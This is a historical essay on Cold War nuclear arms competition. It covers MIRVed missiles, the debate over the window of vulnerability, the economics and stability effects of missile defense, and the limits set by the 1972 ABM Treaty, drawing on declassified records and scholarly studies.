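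The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVed missiles in 1974. It built three types, which Americans called the SS-17, SS-19 and SS-18. The SS-17 carried four warheads, the SS-19 six, and the SS-18 eight, or ten in a later version. The government had meant to test the SS-17 and SS-19 and choose one, but according to Arbatov and Dvorkin, each design bureau had powerful patrons, and the government deployed both. The first Soviet MIRVed submarine missile arrived only in 1977, several years after the American Poseidon.

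In 1975 the two countries had roughly 2,200 ICBM warheads each. By 1980, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the American total had not changed, but the Soviet total had reached 5,630. Harold Brown, President Carter's secretary of defense, said of the Soviets, "When we build, they build; when we stop building, they build." This was true of ICBM warheads in the late 1970s, but during those years the United States was still putting Poseidons on submarines and improving the accuracy of its missiles.

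The SS-18 worried Americans most. It was enormous, and the Soviet Union had 308 of them. The magazine's figure of more than 3,000 warheads for this force assumes ten on every missile. Soviet records for the mid-1980s, which Podvig reproduces, list 278 missiles with ten warheads each and 30 with one very large warhead, or 2,810 warheads in all. That is still more than enough to aim two at each of about 1,000 American silos.

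### The window of vulnerability

By the late 1970s, many American analysts thought the Soviet Union would soon be able to carry out something close to the ten-warhead exchange in the table. According to one common claim, it could destroy about 90 percent of American ICBMs with as few as 210 of its 1,400 ICBMs.

People who worried that a Soviet strike could destroy American missile silos mostly feared blackmail, and few expected a sudden attack. After such a strike, the United States would still have submarine missiles, but these were too inaccurate to destroy the remaining Soviet silos. The president could attack Soviet cities, but the Soviet Union would still have enough missiles to destroy American cities in return, so he might do nothing. Soviet leaders who understood this could take more risks around the world without firing a missile. New American missiles would not arrive until the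 mid to late 1980s, and people who accepted the argument called the years until then a "window of vulnerability."

In 1976 the argument gained support from Team B, an outside panel that the US government had set up to challenge its own intelligence analysts. The panel rated Soviet missiles as more accurate than the analysts had, and thought Moscow was seeking the ability to strike first. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* (1981) noted that Kissinger had backed the idea that several perilous years lay ahead, but also that the idea was entirely Western and no Soviet authority had endorsed it.

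A few years earlier, senior officials had been less worried in private about a Soviet first strike. In 1974 Kissinger told colleagues, "We are the only ones who could gain in a first strike," because most Soviet weapons were on land. He told Chinese leaders the same year that a successful Soviet first strike was impossible. James Schlesinger, then secretary of defense, told Kissinger that he had never believed the argument that Minuteman missiles were vulnerable.

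The argument also seems weak on its own terms. A Soviet leader would have had to set off some 2,000 nuclear explosions on American soil and trust that the president, who would still have thousands of warheads at sea, would not retaliate. In 1983 a presidential commission led by the retired general Brent Scowcroft reported that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible.

### The search for a place to put the MX

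The United States still wanted an ICBM that could survive an attack. It had begun developing one, the MX, in the 1970s. The MX carried ten accurate warheads of about 300 kilotons each. In 1976 Congress refused to let the Air Force put it in ordinary silos, and successive administrations looked for somewhere else to put it.

| Scheme | How the missiles were supposed to survive | What happened |
|---|---|---|
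| Buried trench | Launchers would move through hundreds of kilometers of concrete tunnel and break through the roof to fire. A force of up to 300 missiles would cost about $35 billion. | The Carter administration canceled it in November 1977. |
| Vertical shelters | Transporters would move 200 missiles among 4,500 holes, so that the Soviets would not know which ones to attack. | Senior Pentagon officials rejected it in December 1978. |
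| "Racetrack" | Transporters would move missiles among horizontal shelters in the deserts of Utah and Nevada. | Carter proposed it in September 1979. A commission under Reagan rejected it. |
| "Dense pack" | Very strong silos would stand so close together that the first explosions would destroy the warheads behind them. | Congress would not pay for it. |
| Minuteman silos | The missiles would have no new form of protection. | Congress approved it in 1983, and 50 missiles went into silos from 1986. |

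The shelter schemes were meant to reverse the exchange ratio, so that an attacker would use more warheads than it destroyed. An attacker who did not know where the 200 missiles were would have to hit all 4,500 shelters. With one warhead per shelter and a 0.8 chance of success, it would use 4,500 warheads to destroy 160 missiles carrying 1,600 warheads. But the Soviet Union could respond by adding warheads, so the schemes made sense only if a shelter cost less than the warhead needed to destroy it.

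The MX thus ended up in the kind of silo it was supposed to replace, where two Soviet warheads might destroy ten American ones. Two State Department officials had warned Kissinger in 1976 that this would give both sides a reason to strike first. They also estimated that an American first strike in the mid-1980s could destroy nearly 90 percent of all Soviet strategic warheads with the MX, and about 60 percent without it. These were calculations about future forces, and probably no president would have relied on them, but a cautious Soviet planner could have made similar ones.

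The Scowcroft Commission also recommended a small mobile missile with only one warhead, which would be a poor target. By one estimate, 1,000 of these missiles, known as Midgetman, would have cost $46 billion to deploy and $107 billion over 20 years. The United States never deployed them.

### The case that both sides lost

Arbatov and Dvorkin think MIRVs were the main cause of almost two decades of costly and dangerous competition. Their evidence is mostly the order in which weapons were deployed, along with American planning documents and their knowledge of Soviet decision-making. In their account, American MIRVs led the Soviet Union to build its own, and Soviet MIRVs on large missiles then gave the United States a reason to build the MX and the Trident II submarine missile. The Soviet Union answered with new silo-based missiles, missiles on trucks and trains, and larger submarines, usually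 about five years after the American version.

Each side spent heavily to offset the other's additions, yet neither could escape retaliation. This is good evidence that both wasted money. The Soviet Union wasted even more by building several missiles to do the same job.

The order of deployment also supports the claim that American MIRVs provoked the Soviet Union to deploy its own, though causation is harder to show. The Soviet Union wanted to catch up with the United States in general, and its design bureaus wanted work, so it might well have built MIRVs eventually even if the Americans had waited. The American decision probably had more effect on how soon the Soviets built MIRVs, and how many, than on whether they built any.

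Arbatov and Dvorkin's evidence on the temptation to strike first is more mixed. They accept that the Soviet Union could not have disarmed the United States even with MIRVs, because it could not find American submarines at sea. Their stronger point is about launch on warning, the practice of firing missiles before an incoming attack arrives. From about the mid-1970s the Soviet Union acquired long-range warning radars, satellites and missiles that it could fire quickly, and its forces practiced launching on warning. Arbatov and Dvorkin say this might have happened anyway once the technology existed, but they think growing American counterforce capability made it a higher priority. Soviet planners readily accepted the practice and did not consider how a false alarm could start a war, which could happen even if neither government saw any advantage in striking first.

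They also blame MIRVs for the lack of a major treaty in force between 1972 and 1991. A review of the chapter in South Asian Voices, an online forum of the Stimson Center, objects that political decisions mattered too. It suggests that the failure to deal with MIRVs might show how poorly negotiators could control new technology, not that MIRVs made the negotiations fail. The objection seems fair, since the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, for example, helped end any chance that the US Senate would approve the 1979 SALT II treaty.

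Using "strategic stability" to judge who lost poses another problem. Arbatov and Dvorkin treat it as a shared aim that the two governments came to recognize, but Cameron (2025), in *Negotiating Primacy*, argues that each side in the START I talks used its own version of stability to promote the limits it wanted. If Cameron is right, a government's complaint that a weapon was destabilizing is weak evidence that the weapon made both sides less safe.

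### What Soviet missiles could really do

Podvig had better evidence about Soviet capabilities than earlier writers did. He used the papers of Vitaly Kataev, who advised the Communist Party leadership on the defense industry from 1974 to 1990. The papers include test results, yearly deployment figures and the strength of missile silos.

American intelligence first estimated the CEP (the radius within which half the warheads are expected to land) of the early Soviet MIRVed missiles at about 470 meters, then lowered the estimate to about 400 after the Team B exercise. The Soviet figures were 650 to 700 meters. For the improved versions that followed, the Americans estimated 220 to 280 meters, while Soviet planners used 350 to 400. Missiles as accurate as the Americans feared did not enter service until 1988.

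These errors matter because the formula squares the CEP. If two warheads with a CEP of 250 meters together have an 80 percent chance of destroying a silo, two with a CEP of 375 meters have only about a 51 percent chance, all else being equal. In 1981 US intelligence thought a Soviet attack with two warheads per silo could already destroy 75 to 80 percent of the Minuteman silos. Podvig calculates that the Soviet Union barely reached that capability in 1991, the year it collapsed. His conclusion that it "never" could have destroyed most of the Minuteman force is perhaps a little too strong for 1991, but it holds for the whole of the supposed window.

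The Americans also overestimated how well Soviet silos would survive an attack. In 1979 about 40 percent of the silos could withstand no more than 150 pounds per square inch, and most of these only 30. The strongest were built to withstand 1,500. Some American estimates had been 5,000 or even 15,000 to 25,000. Podvig thinks about 300 Soviet ICBMs would have survived an American first strike in 1979, whereas US intelligence had put the number at about 650 a year earlier. He thinks the number fell after 1979 as American missiles improved.

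Podvig's findings undercut the claim that MIRVs gave Soviet leaders a good reason to strike first in the 1970s or early 1980s. But they strengthen the case that MIRVs provoked counter-deployments, because the United States built new weapons partly in answer to a capability the Soviet Union did not have. MIRVs made this kind of mistake easier because the threat to Minuteman depended on a difference of about 100 meters in the accuracy of Soviet missiles. American satellites could count silos, but their photographs could not show that difference.

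Podvig also argues that the Soviets were mainly trying to make sure they could retaliate. They spent heavily on missiles that could fly after a nearby nuclear explosion, on mobile launchers and on communications that would survive an attack. In the late 1970s they considered deploying guided warheads, which would have been much more accurate, but did not go ahead. They planned to stop at 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads in the early 1980s, while American intelligence predicted about 10,000 by 1988.

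This evidence about motives is less decisive than the test results. A government can want a secure second strike and still welcome the ability to destroy enemy silos. Arbatov and Dvorkin describe military planners who constantly looked for ways to gain an advantage in a nuclear war and left politicians to worry about whether one would start. The Soviet program also seems to have owed much to inertia and the interests of the design bureaus, as Podvig himself stresses. That weakens any account in which each side simply responded to the other.

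### Did the United States come out ahead?

Green and Long use minutes and memos from the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations to show that many American officials wanted weapons that could destroy silos and expected to benefit from having them.

The United States benefited because the two forces differed. In 1978 the State Department noted that about 70 percent of Soviet strategic warheads were on ICBMs, compared with 20 percent of American ones. If both sides could destroy all the other's silos, the Soviet Union would lose a far larger share of its warheads. Some American officials understood this. When Kissinger objected in 1974 that cutting the number of missiles in a world of MIRVs would be destabilizing, Nitze answered that it would help the United States overall, because the Soviets would have fewer targets to protect and less capacity to strike back. American war plans that year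 called for at least one warhead on every Soviet ICBM site, bomber base and missile submarine base in an all-out attack on Soviet nuclear forces.

Soviet submarines and mobile missiles may not have been entirely safe either. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) argues that American intelligence tracked them more successfully, during and after the Cold War, than most scholars have recognized. If so, a secure second strike is harder to get and keep than is usually claimed.

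If these scholars are right, the standard account may be wrong about the American payoffs, and the United States may have had reason to prefer an arms race to a ban. In that case, some of the money also bought a real military advantage and was not wasted.

American officials were much less confident than this suggests. Kissinger thought the United States could never have enough strategic weapons for an overwhelming advantage. Brown expected a limited nuclear exchange to become an unlimited one. In a 1978 review, the Carter administration admitted that the country could not meaningfully limit the damage to its own society, though it was reluctant to give up that aim.

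Many of these officials cared more about appearances. They worried that if the United States seemed to be behind, allies would lose confidence and Soviet leaders would become bolder. As Schlesinger put it, "Simple people look at the difference in numbers and see us behind." Green and Long's documents are good evidence of why officials wanted the weapons, but much weaker evidence that the weapons held NATO together or made the Soviet Union more cautious.

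An American advantage would also have made a crisis more dangerous, because the more easily the United States could find Soviet submarines and destroy silos, the more reason Soviet leaders had to launch on warning. Evidence of that advantage therefore weakens the argument that the money was wasted, but supports the claim that counterforce weapons made both sides quicker to fire.

The Soviet Union was probably worse off than if neither side had built MIRVs. It spent enormous sums on missiles in silos that the United States was learning to destroy. It is less certain that the United States was worse off. In 1980 it faced roughly 1,400 Soviet ICBMs carrying 5,630 warheads, instead of the 1,400 or so they would have carried with one warhead each. In return, it had an option to attack Soviet forces, but its own leaders doubted that this would save the country. The United States seems to have been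 worse off overall, unless its nuclear lead did as much to hold the alliance together as officials hoped.

### More accurate weapons and smaller arsenals

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, extend the argument to the present. They argue that deterrence used to depend on arsenals being impossible to destroy completely in a first strike, and that more accurate weapons and better sensors for finding hidden ones are now removing that protection. They conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal.

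Lieber and Press's warning about reductions follows from the exchange example. If each side has 1,000 ten-warhead missiles and each warhead has a 0.8 chance of destroying its target, 40 of the victim's missiles are expected to survive. If the chance rises to 0.9, only 10 are. If both sides also cut their forces to 100 missiles, the expected number of survivors falls to one. Lieber and Press point out that combining the two steps can make a disarming strike much easier, even though either might look sensible by itself.

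Instead of keeping more weapons, both sides could limit each missile to one warhead. If each side had 100 such missiles, with the same 0.9 chance that a warhead destroys its target, an attacker would have to fire all 100 to destroy 90. It would then have none left, while the other side would still have 10. Kissinger had come to support this kind of solution by 1983, when he called for eliminating multiple warheads altogether.

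Lieber and Press make a good case that second-strike forces can become vulnerable, so counterforce weapons are not always wasted. But they also expect countries to keep varied retaliatory forces as insurance against a rival's breakthroughs. If the United States follows their advice and its rivals respond this way, it may have to build more counterforce weapons just to keep the advantage it started with.

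## How can a shield against missiles endanger both sides?

Missile defenses threaten a country's ability to retaliate by destroying its missiles in flight, while multiple warheads make it easier to destroy those missiles before launch. A defense that would be nearly useless against a full attack can still matter a great deal if a first strike has destroyed most of the enemy's weapons.

### A weak shield against a damaged force

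Suppose states A and B have 1,000 warheads each, and either would destroy 800 of the other's by striking first. A then builds 150 interceptors, each of which always destroys one warhead. The table shows how many of B's warheads reach A.

| | A has no shield | A has 150 interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| B attacks with its whole force | 1,000 | 850 |
| B retaliates after A's first strike | 200 | 50 |

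The interceptors stop 150 warheads either way, but they help A much more if it has struck first. The first few hundred warheads do most of the damage, because an attacker soon runs out of large cities. Robert McNamara, US secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, said in his speech *Mutual Deterrence* (1967) that 400 American weapons could kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Stopping 150 of 1,000 warheads would therefore change little, while stopping 150 of 200 might save most of A's cities. In Ellsberg's terms, the shield lowers F, the damage A expects from a war it starts, much more than it lowers S.

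B now has to worry that A will be more willing to attack. B also has more reason to launch on warning, since it could land 850 warheads by firing immediately but only 50 by waiting for A's strike. This puts A in more danger too, even if A never meant to attack.

B can also build more warheads. For 200 to reach A after a first strike, as before, 350 must survive. If A can still destroy four-fifths of B's force, B needs 1,750 warheads, and A would face 1,600 in a full attack instead of the 1,000 it faced before it bought the shield. If B can put its new warheads on submarines that A cannot find, it needs only 150 more. A would then be no safer than before it bought the shield, and both sides would have spent money.

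Critics call missile defense both useless and dangerous, and the two criticisms are consistent if a shield would fail against an intact force but might work against one already damaged by an attack. In a 1986 interview, WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara said that defenses probably would not work, would cost too much, would lead the other side to offset them, and might tempt it to strike first in a crisis. The other side cannot test the shield, so it has to allow for the possibility that the shield works better than the engineers who built it expect.

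### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio compares what an attacker pays to get one more warhead through with what the defender pays to stop it. If the warhead costs $10 million and stopping it costs $30 million, the ratio is 1 to 3, and the attacker can cancel any improvement in the shield for a third of what it cost the defender. In the 1960s most American officials thought the ratio favored the attacker. McNamara set out the reasons in late 1966 in a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* on Nike-X, the missile defense the US Army was developing.

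Part of Nike-X was a point defense, which waits until warheads are close to their targets. Its Sprint interceptor could climb to 80,000 feet in ten seconds but had a range of only 25 miles. The defender therefore has to decide in advance which cities to protect, and the attacker can choose its targets later. Suppose 25 cities have interceptors and the attacker adds ten warheads. All ten might be aimed at any one city, so the defender needs ten more interceptors at each, or 250 in total. The attacker could also set off warheads on the ground outside the defended zone and let the wind carry the fallout in.

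An area defense intercepts warheads far above the atmosphere and covers a much larger region than a point defense. The planned Spartan missile would reach more than 400 nautical miles, so about a dozen batteries could give the whole continental United States some protection. But in space a light decoy travels like a warhead. Suppose B's 200 surviving warheads fly with 800 decoys that A cannot tell apart from them. A's 150 interceptors then hit 30 warheads on average, and 170 get through, compared with 50 if there were no decoys. The atmosphere exposes light decoys by slowing them more than warheads, but a defender that waits for this has to rely on point defense.

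An attacker can also saturate a defense by sending more objects than its radars can follow. Nike-X's new radars steered their beams electronically and could track many more objects than older radars, which had to turn mechanically. But nuclear explosions at high altitude, including those of the defender's own interceptors, create regions that radar cannot penetrate. McNamara admitted that the United States did not know how many such explosions would blind its radars.

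### Planning for a shield that might exist

The Soviet Union began deploying missile defenses first. It intercepted a ballistic missile in 1961 and then began building a system around Moscow that Americans called Galosh, as the Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev recalls in his memoirs (Timerbaev (2023)). In late 1966 McNamara expected Galosh to have 96 launchers by 1970 or 1971. US intelligence thought it could defend against a small attack but not a very heavy one. The Soviets were also building a network farther northwest, which Americans called Tallinn. Analysts disagreed about whether it was meant to stop aircraft, missiles or both.

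McNamara recalled in 1986 that a new missile took five to seven years to go from order to deployment, so American planners had to guess what the Soviet Union might have by then. He planned for what he called the "most probable worst case". In 1966 he told Johnson to assume that the Soviets would have some kind of missile defense around their major cities by the early 1970s. One of his planning cases included 7,200 Soviet interceptors in 1974, though he acknowledged that this exceeded the intelligence projections.

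Partly as a hedge against a nationwide Soviet missile defense, the United States sped up work on the Poseidon and went ahead with the Minuteman III, its first missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads (MIRVs). These missiles would add thousands of warheads to its arsenal. It had already spent about $1.2 billion in five or six years on decoys and other ways to get past defenses. The Soviet Union never built a nationwide missile defense. By January 1967 McNamara had new evidence that the Tallinn system was probably meant to shoot down aircraft, and the Soviet Union never extended its Galosh missile defense beyond Moscow.

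Galosh, the missile shield around Moscow, also gave the Americans new targets. A declassified history shows that US Strategic Air Command planned massive nuclear strikes on Soviet anti-missile sites, according to Unredacted (2017), a blog of the National Security Archive. The shield may have increased the number of warheads aimed at the Moscow area.

The American program moved more slowly. In 1959 the Army proposed to deploy Nike-Zeus, the forerunner of Nike-X, for $13 to $14 billion, and President Eisenhower refused. McNamara later said that the government would have had to tear out most of the system almost before it was working, because the technology had advanced. By late 1966 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to deploy Nike-X around 25 cities, and Congress had voted about $168 million to prepare for production.

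### McNamara's figures

McNamara's staff estimated how many Americans would die in an all-out nuclear war in 1976, with and without Nike-X. They assumed that the Soviet Union might respond by building mobile missiles, 200 against a system defending 25 cities or 650 against one defending 50. The table gives deaths in millions.

| US defense | Soviets strike first, no Soviet response | Soviets strike first, after a Soviet response | US strikes first, no Soviet response | US strikes first, after a Soviet response |
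|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Nike-X | 100 | – | 80 | – |
| 25 cities, $9.9 billion | 15 | 90 | 15 | 75 |
| 50 cities, $19.4 billion | 10 | 75 | 5 | 70 |

McNamara thought the Soviets would base their response to an American missile defense on the cases in which the United States struck first. If they did not respond, the larger system would cut the number of Americans that Soviet retaliation could kill from 80 million to 5 million. He was virtually certain that Moscow would not accept this, and concluded that both sides would spend much more "without any gain in real security to either side."

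McNamara's own numbers do not fully support that conclusion. Even after the Soviet response, the 50-city system would have saved 25 million Americans in a Soviet first strike. But the estimates assumed that Nike-X would work well, and they left out deaths from firestorms, disease and social breakdown. He also expected the real costs to be 50 to 100 percent higher.

The cost to the Soviets of offsetting each dollar of American missile defense depended on how many Americans they thought they had to be able to kill. If threatening 22 million deaths was enough to deter Washington, it would cost them 25 cents. Threatening 44 million would cost a dollar, and 66 million about $1.67. Offense was therefore cheaper than defense only if the Soviets could settle for threatening fewer than 44 million deaths. Time's *The ABM* noted that some experts disputed that an attacker could always offset defenses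 cheaply.

The figures also give mixed support to the fear that a shield makes striking first more tempting. Without a Soviet response, the 50-city system lowers Ellsberg's threshold for the United States from 0.8 to 0.5, but the 25-city system raises it to 1, because 15 million Americans die whoever strikes first. McNamara warned that small changes in the assumed attack could change the results a lot, so the ratios do not prove much. Soviet leaders would probably have worried more about total American deaths, because a president who expected to lose 5 million people rather than 80 million might take much greater risks in a crisis.

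### Kosygin and McNamara in 1967

*Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967*, a White House memo, records the arguments Johnson heard for and against the Nike-X missile shield. General Earle Wheeler, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, said it would make Soviet leaders less sure of what an attack could achieve, and therefore more cautious. He also thought it would show that the United States was not planning a first strike. The physicist Herbert York replied that a shield would save lives only if it were the last move in the arms race. He expected the Soviets to respond, and thought the shield would therefore put more American lives at risk.

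The next month, the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, told a press conference in London that defensive systems did not cause arms races and were "a factor preventing the annihilation of people", as Anderson (1967) reported in *Russians Agree to Missile Talks*. He was harsher in private about the argument that offense was cheaper, asking British ministers what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way", according to the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967).

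Johnson and Kosygin met in June at Glassboro, New Jersey. Over lunch, McNamara told Kosygin that the United States would answer a Soviet shield by adding offensive weapons, and proposed talks on limiting both. As McNamara remembered it in 1986, Kosygin turned red, pounded the table and said, "Defense is moral; offense is immoral!" Benjamin Read described a calmer exchange in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*. In his account, Kosygin blamed offensive weapons for world tension, said he was shocked by McNamara's cost argument, and wanted any agreement to cover offense and defense together.

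Writers often quote Kosygin as telling McNamara at Glassboro that missile defenses save lives. He probably said it in London, where the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ride a Crooked Mile in Space* also places the remark. He certainly held that view, but he understood the American argument better than the story suggests, telling the British he fully understood that one side's defenses encouraged the other to build more offensive weapons. He also predicted that if governments stopped building defenses, they would spend the savings on offense. This was a good objection to limiting defenses alone, and the growth in warheads during the 1970s seems to support it.

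Some other Soviet officials already agreed with McNamara. Timerbaev's superior at the Foreign Ministry thought that an effective nationwide defense was almost impossible and that trying to build one would provoke a larger American buildup. But Aleksandr Shchukin, one of the main advocates of the Soviet missile defense system, kept asking Timerbaev how anyone could forbid defense.

In a speech in San Francisco on September 18, 1967, McNamara argued that a heavy American shield would strongly motivate the Soviets to add enough offensive weapons to cancel it out. He called this the "action-reaction phenomenon". Then, as the University of Toronto's *U.S. Department of Defense Press Release* (1967) describes, he announced that the United States would build a lighter system aimed at China. This became Sentinel. Time reported that he also warned in the speech of "a kind of mad momentum" in the development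 of nuclear weapons. Eight months earlier, he had told Johnson that even a thin system would be virtually impossible to stop once begun.

### Defending missiles instead of cities

The argument against shields applies mainly to those that defend cities. A shield around missile silos can instead reduce the danger. Suppose B has the 150 interceptors instead of A, and puts them around its 1,000 silos. A aims one warhead at each silo, and each warhead that gets through has a 0.8 chance of destroying its target. The interceptors stop 150 warheads, so A destroys 680 missiles and B keeps 320, compared with 200 if it had no interceptors. This makes B's retaliation more certain but doesn't protect B's population from A's retaliation.

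Defending silos is also easier than defending cities, because a country can still retaliate with a third of its missiles, whereas losing two-thirds of its cities would be a catastrophe. In McNamara's worst case for 1974, only 90 Minuteman missiles would survive a Soviet attack without a defense, but 280 would survive with a light defense costing about $4 billion. An attacker that targeted the radars first could reduce the 280 by perhaps 90.

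The other side has to be able to tell which kind of defense it faces, and that can be difficult. A Sprint battery beside a missile field in North Dakota cannot protect Chicago, but Spartan missiles and long-range radars can help defend both the missile field and the city. In 1969 Melvin Laird, President Nixon's secretary of defense, told the Senate that Sentinel had been ambiguous. He said it could have grown into a heavy defense of cities, or looked like a way to protect them "from surviving Soviet missiles after a surprise attack by the United States." Wheeler had expected a city defense to reassure Moscow about the risk of such an attack.

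Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard in March 1969. The new plan reduced the number of sites from 17 to 12 and began with missile fields in North Dakota and Montana. This made it clearer that the system was meant to protect missiles, but a suspicious Soviet planner could still wonder whether the United States might later extend it to cities.

### Is it wrong to leave people exposed?

Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, objected that a government should protect its people, not deliberately leave them open to attack. He popularized the acronym MAD, for "mutual assured destruction", to ridicule the policy. Many supporters of missile defense still find his objection the most persuasive argument for it. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, a study for the National Institute for Public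 Policy, another US think tank, complain that Washington had never before let an adversary hold its citizens hostage in the interest of "stability".

The objection has little force if the shield would soon be useless. But by McNamara's figures, the 50-city system might have reduced American deaths from 100 million to 75 million, which is a serious reason to want it. The government would also have to consider whether the system made war more likely. If war has probability p without the shield and p′ with it, expected deaths fall only if 75p′ is less than 100p, which means the shield must raise the chance of war by less than a third. For the 25-city system, which leaves 90 million dead, the limit is about 11 percent.

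Nobody could estimate the effect on the chance of war that precisely, so this calculation cannot settle the dispute. It does show how someone could oppose missile defenses for a city out of concern for its residents.

### Small arsenals and accidents

A shield that cannot stop 1,000 warheads might stop 20. McNamara estimated that a light defense would reduce American deaths in a Chinese attack from 5 million to none if China had 25 missiles, and from 10 million to 1 million if it had 75. The same defense could make it harder for a country to threaten the United States with one or two missiles. It could also stop a missile launched by accident, which is a real advantage because deterrence does not prevent accidents.

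Johnson's science advisers doubted that the system was worth building against China. Jerome Wiesner thought ordinary deterrence would work, since China was extremely vulnerable to nuclear attack. George Kistiakowsky pointed out that China could get around the system by using submarines or exploding a bomb off the American coast. He also expected irresistible pressure to expand it. McNamara also worried that places like Tampa and Sacramento would demand the same protection as New York. He considered the decision on a thin system "marginal".

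A shield's effect on a rival depends on how many of the rival's warheads would survive a first strike. If 200 of B's warheads would survive, 20 interceptors would reduce its retaliation to 180, a loss B could probably ignore. If only 30 would survive, the same interceptors would stop most of its retaliation. A limited shield may therefore bother a country with a large, secure arsenal very little but alarm one with a small arsenal. Even a shield built to stop a stray missile launched by accident may frighten a weaker nuclear power. Later American defenses, including the Golden Dome plan of the 2020s, have raised the same problem.

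### Did one side's weapons drive the other's?

McNamara said in San Francisco that a nuclear buildup on either side would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side." If he was wrong, part of the case against missile defense is weaker.

Wohlstetter challenged him in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). He compared American forecasts from the 1960s with the forces the Soviets later deployed and found that the forecasts had usually been too low. He also found that American spending on strategic forces had been falling. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that Americans kept exaggerating the Soviet threat and then overspending in response.

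Forecasts can be too low while planners still buy enough for something worse, and McNamara's own memo contains an example. In 1965 US intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 200 to 250 SS-11 missiles by mid-1968, and a year later it expected 320 to 400. But McNamara wrote that the faster deployment was still within the "higher than expected" case on which he had based the US program. The errors also varied by weapon. Americans overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles in the 1970s and planned for far more Soviet interceptors than ever appeared.

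Spending is an imperfect measure too. Trachtenberg and colleagues point out that total US defense spending fell 38 percent in real terms between 1968 and 1978. Yet MIRVs roughly doubled the number of American strategic warheads between 1970 and 1978. A country can add a lot of nuclear firepower while its defense budget shrinks, especially at the end of a conventional war like Vietnam.

Trachtenberg and colleagues examined major changes in US nuclear policy from the late 1960s to the present and interviewed more than a dozen former senior officials. They accept that the two sides influenced each other, but they deny that the United States led the arms race or that the Soviet Union would have held back if Washington had. They note that Moscow kept building missiles, including ones that could threaten silos, after Washington gave up defending its cities. They also cite a 1995 study for the Pentagon,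 which found that Soviet planners responded to American technical advances but that the number of weapons depended more on the defense industry's need for steady production.

The Soviets may also have responded to American air defenses in the 1950s and early 1960s by putting less emphasis on bombers. Richard Perle, a former Reagan administration official, said that when McNamara stopped at 1,000 Minuteman silos, he gave Soviet planners a fixed number of targets to design their forces around.

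This is good evidence against McNamara's word "necessarily" and against expecting a rival to copy unilateral restraint. It is weaker evidence about mutual restraint, because the United States added thousands of warheads while giving up a nationwide shield. The Soviet buildup therefore does not show what Moscow would have done if both sides had limited both kinds of weapon. Most of those interviewed were American officials, some of whom had worked on the policies, and Soviet records might be a better guide to Soviet motives than their accounts.

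The best-documented reaction to a missile defense in the 1960s was the American decision to hedge with the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles. This fits the study's claim that Washington did not always lead, but also supports the prediction that a nuclear power will add weapons when it thinks a shield threatens its ability to retaliate. Nobody can say whether the Soviets would have responded to Nike-X the same way, because the United States never deployed it around its cities.

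Even if B never built another warhead, A's shield would make a crisis more dangerous by giving B more reason to fire early.

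## Why did the superpowers limit missile defenses in 1972 but not multiple warheads?

On May 26, 1972, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow that came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). In the ABM Treaty, both governments gave up nationwide missile defense. The Interim Agreement froze their numbers of missile launchers for five years but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry.

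Both governments doubted that they would gain much from a race in missile defenses. But the United States was years ahead in multiple warheads (MIRVs) and expected to stay ahead, so its leaders had little interest in a ban until the Soviet Union began to catch up. By then, the United States had little to offer in return for one.

### What the ABM Treaty banned

In Article I of the ABM Treaty (1972, University of Minnesota Human Rights Library), each side promised not to defend its national territory against long-range missiles and not to "provide a base for such a defense." However, the treaty allowed each side to defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos. Each area could have a radius of 150 kilometers and hold up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. The centers of the two areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart so that they could not merge into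 a regional defense.

In 1974 a protocol cut the limit to one area each. The Soviet Union kept its defense of Moscow, and the United States kept the Safeguard site it was building near Grand Forks, North Dakota. Neither had built a second site. According to *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001), Congress did not want to pay for a defense of Washington and soon shut down the Grand Forks site.

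One hundred interceptors could do very little against the forces of the time. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, estimated that the missiles SALT I allowed the United States would carry about 5,900 warheads. If every interceptor around Moscow destroyed one warhead, the defense would stop less than 2 percent of them. Even if a Soviet first strike had destroyed four-fifths of the American warheads, the defense would stop only about 8 percent of the rest.

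Most of the other articles were there to stop either side from getting around these limits.

| What each side agreed not to do | How it could otherwise have expanded its defense |
|---|---|
| Develop, test or deploy ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land | By defending places outside the permitted areas |
| Build launchers that reload rapidly or fire several interceptors at once, or interceptors with several independently guided warheads | By getting many more than 100 shots from 100 launchers |
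| Give anti-aircraft missiles the ability to stop long-range missiles, or test them for that purpose | By converting an existing air defense network |
| Build new early-warning radars anywhere except on the edge of its territory, facing outward | By using them to guide interceptors in the interior |
| Transfer ABM systems to other countries or deploy them abroad | By putting part of the system on an ally's territory |

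The two governments therefore did ban one kind of multiple warhead, but only on interceptors.

The treaty's rules on radars were unusually detailed. Each side feared a breakout, a rapid move from compliance to a militarily important advantage. A nationwide defense needs large phased-array radars, the electronically steered kind developed for Nike-X, which take longer to build than any other part of the system and are too big to hide. A country that secretly stockpiled interceptors would still need several years to build the radars, and the other side could see them going up. The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* also says that cheating would become apparent long before it mattered militarily.

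The negotiators even limited radar power. With a few exceptions, they banned phased-array radars whose average power in watts, multiplied by antenna area in square meters, exceeded three million. A radar with a 100-square-meter antenna could therefore emit up to 30 kilowatts on average. The Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) shows that one exception was for radars that track objects in space. The Soviet Union later relied on this exception.

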